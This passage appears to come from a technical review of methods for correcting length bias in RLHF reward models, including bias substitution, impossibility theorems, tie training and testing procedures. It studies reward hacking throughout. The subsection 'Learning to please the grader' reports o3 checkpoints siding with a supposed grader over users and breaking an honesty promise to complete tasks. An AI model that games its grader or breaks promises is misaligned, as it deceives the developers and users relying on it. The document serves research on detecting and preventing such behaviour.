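Sycophancy was a plausible side effect of the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might favour them. But endorsing someone's behaviour differs from giving in when challenged, and the small Llama model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers before training, which left less room for sycophancy to increase.

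### Redirected pressure or compression?

In the runs without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning alone. Lamparth and colleagues explain the damage as bias substitution, in which optimization pressure shifts from length to confidence. They cite evidence that reward models favour confident answers and give lower scores to correct answers that hedge.

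Compression could also produce these results, without the policy exploiting any new source of reward. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but I think" lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so training favors dropping it even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning before the conclusion.

Several details of the data favour this simpler explanation:

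- Any taste for confidence in the reward model was the same in all twelve runs, yet the policy did not become more confident at $\lambda=0$. Length was not absorbing much pressure there either, since answers grew by only 12 tokens, possibly because of the 256-token limit.
- At $\lambda=4$, answers were about as long as before training, and neither accuracy nor confidence changed clearly. The clear harm came with the stronger penalty, which pushed answers well below their original length. (With four seeds, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect at $\lambda=4$.)
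- Most of the overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Of that increase of 0.19, the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 and the rise in confidence for 0.04.

But compression does not explain everything. On TriviaQA the model stated its confidence as a number, and 0.95 takes about as many tokens as 0.80. The required answer was also little more than a guess and that number, so there was not much to compress. Under either explanation, a habit the policy learned on UltraFeedback must have carried over to TriviaQA. The researchers did not report how long the TriviaQA answers were.

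Refusals may also explain the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not count them but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared answers with a key. That argument is weak, since a refusal wouldn't match the key and would count as wrong. They also cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty under PPO to three larger models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. The accuracy interval at $\lambda=8$ is also suspiciously wide. It spans 23 points, whereas sampling error alone on 1,000 questions would give a span of about 6, so the four runs must have differed widely. Some may have lost much of their accuracy while others lost little.

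A control with equally short answers would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could train the same model without the reward model, using only a length target and the KL penalty, until its answers average 170 tokens. If accuracy falls and confidence rises as before, compression is enough to explain the result. If neither happens, the reward model's scoring must have contributed. A second test would keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's bias toward confidence, perhaps with the probe that Fein and colleagues developed. If substitution is the explanation, confidence should then stop rising. Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward model scores confident answers higher at equal length. A positive result would show that confidence is rewarded, but not that the policy became more confident because of that reward.

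Under either explanation, the result meets their definition of bias substitution, because an off-target feature increased and quality fell. But the remedy depends on the cause. If compression was the cause, a weaker penalty or a minimum length might prevent the problem. If the policy was optimizing for confidence, the developer would have to correct the reward for confidence too, and then check whether the policy starts exploiting another feature.

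The experiment covers one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers also chose a fixed penalty, whereas AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena estimate their corrections from data. A coefficient fitted to this reward model's length bias might have been much smaller than 8 and done less harm. The result is therefore better evidence about crude penalties than about statistical correction in general.

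### Training methods that report success

Several newer methods change what the model learns from preference data instead of deducting points for length.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train a reward model to judge whether an answer's length suits the request. They add training pairs that have one answer and two prompts, one of which includes a length requirement, to the ordinary pairs that have one prompt and two answers. For example, a 150-word answer should score lower under "explain inflation in at most 100 words" than under "explain inflation". Because the answer is identical in both cases, the model can't explain the difference by length alone and has to take the prompt's length requirement into account.

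Cai and colleagues report that the resulting reward models outperformed ODIN and other length corrections. They also adapted the method to DPO, and the resulting policies won more quality comparisons than the alternatives while writing shorter answers.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features. They analyse a simplified version of DPO in which the policy gives each feature a weight. In the simplest case, where the product of the quality and length differences averages zero, the weight on length is

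$$\theta_{\text{length}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{mean length difference}}{\text{mean squared length difference}}.$$

The differences are between preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is a training constant. Suppose a developer adds one tie for every existing pair, with length differences of the same typical size but no tendency for the longer or shorter answer to be preferred. The mean length difference halves and the mean square stays the same, so the weight on length halves. The weight on quality follows the same formula with quality differences, which are zero in a tie. Both the numerator and the denominator therefore halve, and the weight on quality doesn't change.

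More data of the original kind would not help, because the averages would be the same. Length can also gain weight when preferred answers are not longer than rejected ones on average, if differences in length and quality tend to be correlated. Moya and colleagues report that tie training made large language models rely less on surface features without lowering accuracy on data like the training set.

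Ties have an advantage over a length penalty because they act on every surface feature that differs within the pairs, even those nobody has identified. If tied answers differ in tone as well as length, training weakens the influence of both, which leaves fewer features to exploit. But equally good answers are hard to find. In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter raised the case where a developer who inspects answers carefully can only judge whether they look equally good. The reply was that tie training can't do better than that inspection, though it still reduces reliance on cruder cues. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on the method by choosing which ties to use when the training budget is limited.

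Other methods try to discover the irrelevant features automatically. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. Training removes from the other part whatever lets a second predictor guess the preferred answer. The paper reports better policies after PPO and rewards that respond less to length and sycophancy. But the part that sets the reward learns to predict human preferences, so it could still include a confident tone that raters like. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this limit explicit. Without information about which features are irrelevant, its method compares raters and keeps what they all respond to. It can remove a bias that only some raters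 have, but it can't distinguish a bias they all share from real quality.

Changing the training data can have side effects as well. When Wang and colleagues reweighted preference pairs to reduce style bias, accuracy collapsed on the RM-Bench safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. They could diagnose the problem because RM-Bench reports that category separately, and they traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs. A second reweighting, with separate targets for each type of task, still raised Hard accuracy by 10 points and slightly improved overall RM-Bench accuracy, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

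Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found none that measured how confident the trained policy's answers were. The methods reported as successful may have avoided the side effect seen in the GRPO experiment, but the published results don't show whether they did.

### Learning to please the grader

So far, reward hacking has meant that a policy picks up particular features, such as length or a confident tone. A more capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

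The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created disagreements between the grader and users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents about what different parties prefer. In one set, the automatic grader favours double quotation marks in code and users favour single ones, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models respond. If each copy then writes the quotation marks its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

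Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three questions of coding style, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

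They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader said to reward task completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A list of surface features does not capture this habit. The model changed which quotation marks it used when its beliefs about the grader changed, although that choice has no bearing on quality and no style correction includes a term for it. If a developer corrected a judge for length, such a model could stop padding and look for whatever the corrected judge still rewards. That is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned coding tasks and did not involve a corrected judge. Researchers could settle the question with the same test, by giving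 two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which feature a length-corrected judge still rewards and comparing their answers.

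## Why standard tests cannot tell a removed bias from a relocated one

Developers usually check a correction on audit data, a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can guarantee that the correction removed a bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They also prove that measurements on optimized outputs can show whether it did. Both proofs assume a simple model of what a reward depends on and how optimization responds to it.

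### Linear reliance and the subtraction

Linear reliance measures how strongly a reward depends on each of several features across a set of answers. To find it, one fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from all the features at once, and the coefficient of each feature is the reward's reliance on it. If the reward rises by 0.8 points for each standard deviation of length, with the other features held equal, its reliance on length is 0.8. Write $\Phi$ for the list of an answer's features, $\tilde R$ for the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the audit data. The reliances are then the usual least-squares coefficients:

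$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R]$$

The correction subtracts the term for the target feature $\phi_i$:

$$\tilde R'=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i$$

Fitting the same regression to the corrected reward gives a coefficient of exactly zero for the target feature and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This must happen because the regression splits the reward into one term per feature and a remainder that has no linear relationship with any of them, and the correction removes only the target feature's term. If a developer estimates the coefficient on the audit data, finding zero reliance on the same data therefore only confirms that the subtraction was done correctly.

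A reward that does not rely on length at all can still correlate with it. If the corrected reward still favours confidence, and confident answers tend to be short, short answers will still score higher on average.

The coefficient depends on the answers used to estimate it as well as on the reward model. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 300 words and falls beyond that. A regression on short answers gives a positive coefficient, so the correction penalizes length, while a regression on long answers gives a negative one, so the correction rewards length. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a curved reward of this general kind. Shortening the average audit answer by 1.5 standard deviations changed the length coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. With the same reward and starting policy, optimizing against the corrected reward lowered true reward by 0.10 when the correction used the original audit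 data and raised it by 0.14 when it used the shorter answers.

### How optimization responds

In training with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta=1$, an answer with one more point of reward becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to the others.

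For a single feature $x$ with a normal distribution around zero and a reward of $wx$, this multiplication moves the whole bell curve by $w$:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\cdot e^{wx}=e^{w^2/2}\cdot e^{-(x-w)^2/2}$$

With several Gaussian features, the averages move by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $w$ lists the reward's weights and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the features in the starting policy's answers. Each feature therefore moves because of its own weight and because of the weights on features that vary with it. For length and confidence with unit variances, correlation $\rho$ and $\beta=1$,

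$$\text{shift in confidence}=w_{\text{conf}}+\rho\,w_{\text{length}}.$$

In this example, the weights are 1 for length and 0.6 for confidence, and the correction sets the length weight to 0. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected | Length, uncorrected | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
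| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The same correction to the same reward can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how length and confidence are correlated in the starting policy. With a correlation of −0.5, longer answers tend to be more hedged, so the reward's preference for length nearly cancels its direct preference for confidence. Removing the preference for length therefore makes confidence rise. With a correlation of +0.5, the preference for length also raises confidence, so removing it reduces both length and confidence. The negative case is plausible for language models, since Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models can write longer answers when they are unsure.

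Confidence can also rise when the features are uncorrelated, because subtracting a term changes the spread of the reward. In the middle row, the reward's standard deviation falls from 1.17 to 0.6, so the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. PPO software commonly rescales rewards during training to keep their spread stable. If the developer restores the original spread, the weight on confidence grows in proportion. The shift in confidence then becomes 0.87, 1.17 and 1.40 in the three rows, each higher than without the correction. The policy moves as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did under the uncorrected reward, but confidence is the only feature still rewarded.

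### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the corrected reward with one optimized against the original. They check whether true reward changed and whether the average of any off-target feature changed.

| True reward | No off-target feature changed | Some off-target feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
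| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

In a contaminated success, answers improve overall, but some other surface feature also shifts. This is easy to mistake for a clean success because anyone who looks only at quality sees an improvement.

The table includes only spurious features, which carry no information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. Under the formal definition, a change in either direction is drift. The fall in confidence from 1.1 to 0.6 in the example above counts as drift even though most developers would be pleased with it, so a report of drift should give its direction.

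### The impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem applies to any score calculated from audit data, including ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed answers, correlation with true quality and every combination of these. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four starting policies can have identical scores on all such measures even though optimizing them against the corrected reward leads to four different outcomes.

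The proof needs only three features, say length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds all three with equal weight. In the audit data the features are uncorrelated. The correction removes length, so by the formula above, confidence and quality each change by minus their own correlation with length. The four policies differ only in these two correlations.

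| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the two middle cases, which makes confidence fall. Reversing the sign makes it rise and doesn't affect the rest of the argument.)

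All four rows have the same audit data, reward, correction and true reward, so they have the same audit scores. Knowing the true quality of the audit answers doesn't help, because the audit data don't show how features vary together in the policy's own answers.

The theorem may seem obvious, since a test can't detect a difference in something it leaves out, but benchmark builders do leave out the policy. RewardBench and RM-Bench give a reward model one score, and developers then use that model with many different policies. Adding sycophancy questions to such a benchmark enlarges the audit data but adds no information about the policy.

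The one exception is when the audit answers come from the starting policy itself and $\beta$ is known. Weighting each answer by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ then gives an estimate of what the optimized policy would do, without training it. This works only for mild optimization. If optimization moves the average of one Gaussian feature by one standard deviation, 10,000 reweighted answers are about as informative as 3,700 answers sampled from the optimized policy. If it moves the average by three standard deviations, they are about as informative as a single answer, because almost none of the original answers resemble the optimized ones.

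Ranking accuracy has another weakness even when the audit answers come from the right policy. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A correction that shrinks the rewards can therefore change the trained policy in a way that no ranking-based measure would detect.

### What is enough to separate the outcomes

In Lamparth and colleagues' sufficiency theorem, the tester also has the outputs optimized against the original reward and those optimized against the corrected one. If the tester knows the true reward and all the spurious features of both sets, the tester can always identify the outcome. This is because drift and the change in true reward are differences between averages over the two sets, and each pair of values falls in only one cell of the outcome table. The researchers extend both results to DPO under some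 technical conditions.

This mostly restates the definition, but a developer can use it to decide what to measure. True reward is the hard part because nobody can observe it directly for open-ended answers, and a substitute measure can miss the damage. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, a developer who measured quality by MMLU alone would have seen no loss, although accuracy on open trivia questions fell by 15 points.

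The impossibility theorem does not apply to AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate or Chatbot Arena's ratings because they grade the policies' own answers, so they can estimate whether correcting a training reward improved the resulting policy. But neither measures how off-target features changed. A higher win rate could come from a successful correction or a contaminated success, and a lower one could come from bias substitution or overcorrection. If the judge or the voters also favor the off-target feature that grew, the win rate may rise even if the answers did not improve.

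### Do length and sycophancy vary together?

In the theory, a length correction can affect sycophancy only if length and sycophancy vary together or the correction changes the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues estimated this association from the 14,375 replies to Reddit posts mentioned earlier, which Cheng and colleagues had collected for a 2026 study. Replies that an LLM judge had labelled as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). The difference was 73 characters when they did not account for which post each reply belonged to.

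The result depends on the measure of sycophancy. In a separate query, the models had also given a plain verdict on whether the author was at fault. Replies from models that cleared the author were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval just included zero. The two measures agreed on 72% of replies. The endorsement label is more relevant here because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured.

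The association between length and sycophancy may also differ in direction between policies. One study cited by Lamparth and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 to 734 characters. Another, by Beigi and colleagues (2026), found that training a policy to exploit a reward model through either verbosity or sycophancy made it both more verbose and more sycophantic. A length penalty would tend to encourage sycophancy in a model that flatters briefly and discourage it in one that flatters at length.

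None of these figures can go straight into the formula. Each model replied to each Reddit post only once, so the data don't show how length and endorsement vary among one model's possible replies to the same post. Selection and training act on that variation. Sampling 64 replies per post from a single model, as in the best-of-64 test, would provide the missing data.

### How well fixed tests predict results in practice

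The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee, but a test can still be a useful predictor. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, an important factor was whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage. That fits the theory, in which the starting policy helps determine the result.

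The benchmark did worse in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which compared reward models by how much they improved a policy during training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with that improvement, while accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted it much better. A fixed test seems more informative when its answers are closer to those the policy will produce.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Collecting more answers per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

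These studies all compare different reward models, some of which are better than others. Predicting whether a correction will help one reward model is probably harder, because the corrected and uncorrected versions are much more alike. The studies also measured overall performance, so they don't show whether a fixed test can predict drift in confidence or sycophancy.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looked for new exploits after a correction. The researchers trained a policy, identified how it exploited its reward model, and defined a penalty for each exploit. They then built new preference pairs to teach a reward model to avoid these exploits. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and had a reward above the 75th percentile, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty.

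A policy trained against the new reward model still hacked it. Scores on the separate benchmark MindEval first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as they had with the original reward model. The exploits the researchers found in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones. Relocation would produce this pattern, which appeared after a correction aimed at many weaknesses at once. But a repeat run against the original reward model might also have turned up some different exploits, so the whole change can't be attributed to the retraining.

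### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied their outcome table to the 30 published works in their survey. They checked whether each work measured, on optimized outputs, how much the correction changed true reward and how much off-target features changed.

| Published evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but data on off-target features are missing or incomplete | 12 |
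| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on a policy's quality | 13 |

None of the 30 had enough evidence to establish a successful correction. The group of five includes the LOESS calibration and the linear probe, because of the losses in the best-of-64 test. It also includes a length penalty for DPO that Park and colleagues published in 2024. In one Reddit summarization setting, the penalty lowered the win rate against reference summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues said the drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation includes the variation between runs.

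ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, is in the group of twelve. Its developers found that it produced better policies than ordinary reward models at equal answer length. When Bu and colleagues tried it on other data, the policy trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. In a third study, by Kim and colleagues, the ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. But this ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from (17.0%), so the training may have failed. Under the theory, one method can succeed with one policy and fail with another, but differences in data and evaluation could also explain the conflicting results.

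Only a few of the twelve works tracked any feature of the optimized outputs. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) counted refusals of harmless requests. Their correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% in a DPO experiment. In best-of-N selection, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every N they tried. The increase is small and they reported no margin of error, but the other works could have missed a side effect of this type.

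The survey shows a gap in the evidence, but most of the methods may work as intended. Many of the works predate the criteria, and the researchers who wrote the criteria also classified the works. They did apply the criteria to their own work, since three of them had helped develop the probe in the group of five.

### Limits of the theory

The impossibility theorem is an existence proof. Its four starting policies have correlations chosen to produce four outcomes, so it doesn't establish how often real policies differ enough to matter. If length and confidence are nearly uncorrelated in most models, and developers keep the scale of the reward under control, a length correction may rarely affect confidence much.

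Measured drift is also never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. A small study can then miss a large drift because its margins are wide, while a very large study will flag drifts that no user would notice. Checking more features produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The researchers accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

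The theory covers only averages. A policy could become overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones while its average confidence stayed the same, and the outcome table would show no drift. Measures such as AUROC, which compares stated confidence with correctness, can detect some of these cases.

Someone must also choose which features to measure, and an optimizer can exploit features outside that list. Few developers would have thought to count the quotation marks that OpenAI's o3 changed to suit its supposed grader. Correcting several features at once doesn't solve this, because good results then show at most that the optimizer didn't substitute one measured feature for another.

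Finally, how a result is labeled can depend on which features count as spurious. The length-penalty experiment is an example of harmful bias substitution only if confidence is spurious, which Lamparth and colleagues assume. Across trivia questions, stated confidence helped predict which answers were right. If that also holds among different answers to the same question, confidence carries information about quality, so its rise doesn't count as drift and the same result would be overcorrection.

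### A procedure for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a bias report four kinds of evidence. Together they make a workable test:

1. Optimize the same starting policy against the original and the corrected reward, using best-of-N selection or a short training run. Compare the quality of the two sets of outputs with a measure that is independent of the reward, such as an answer key.
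2. Measure off-target features in both sets of outputs. For a length correction, these should include at least confidence and sycophancy, and formatting and refusals are sensible additions. Measure length too, since it may have overshot.
3. Report the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. If it has changed, repeat the comparison with the corrected reward rescaled to its original spread.
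4. Repeat the test with a second starting policy from a different model family. Estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts can't distort it.

This is feasible with best-of-N selection. Testing 500 prompts with 64 answers per prompt and two starting policies requires 64,000 answers. The original and corrected rewards choose from the same answers, so the developer has to check at most 2,000 selected answers for quality and off-target features. A short training run takes more resources but can reveal answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

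Because the fitted coefficient depends on the audit data, the researchers also suggest fitting the correction on at least two audit sets, for example one labelled by people and one by an LLM judge. If the results differ, the correction's success depends on which set is used.

When quality falls and no off-target feature has moved, the next step is to apply the correction at partial strength. Suppose accuracy is 70% without the correction and 68% with it. If half the correction gives 72%, the coefficient was too large and the developer can use a smaller one. If accuracy stays below 70% at every strength, the correction is removing information that the reward model needs, and weakening the correction only makes the drop in accuracy smaller.
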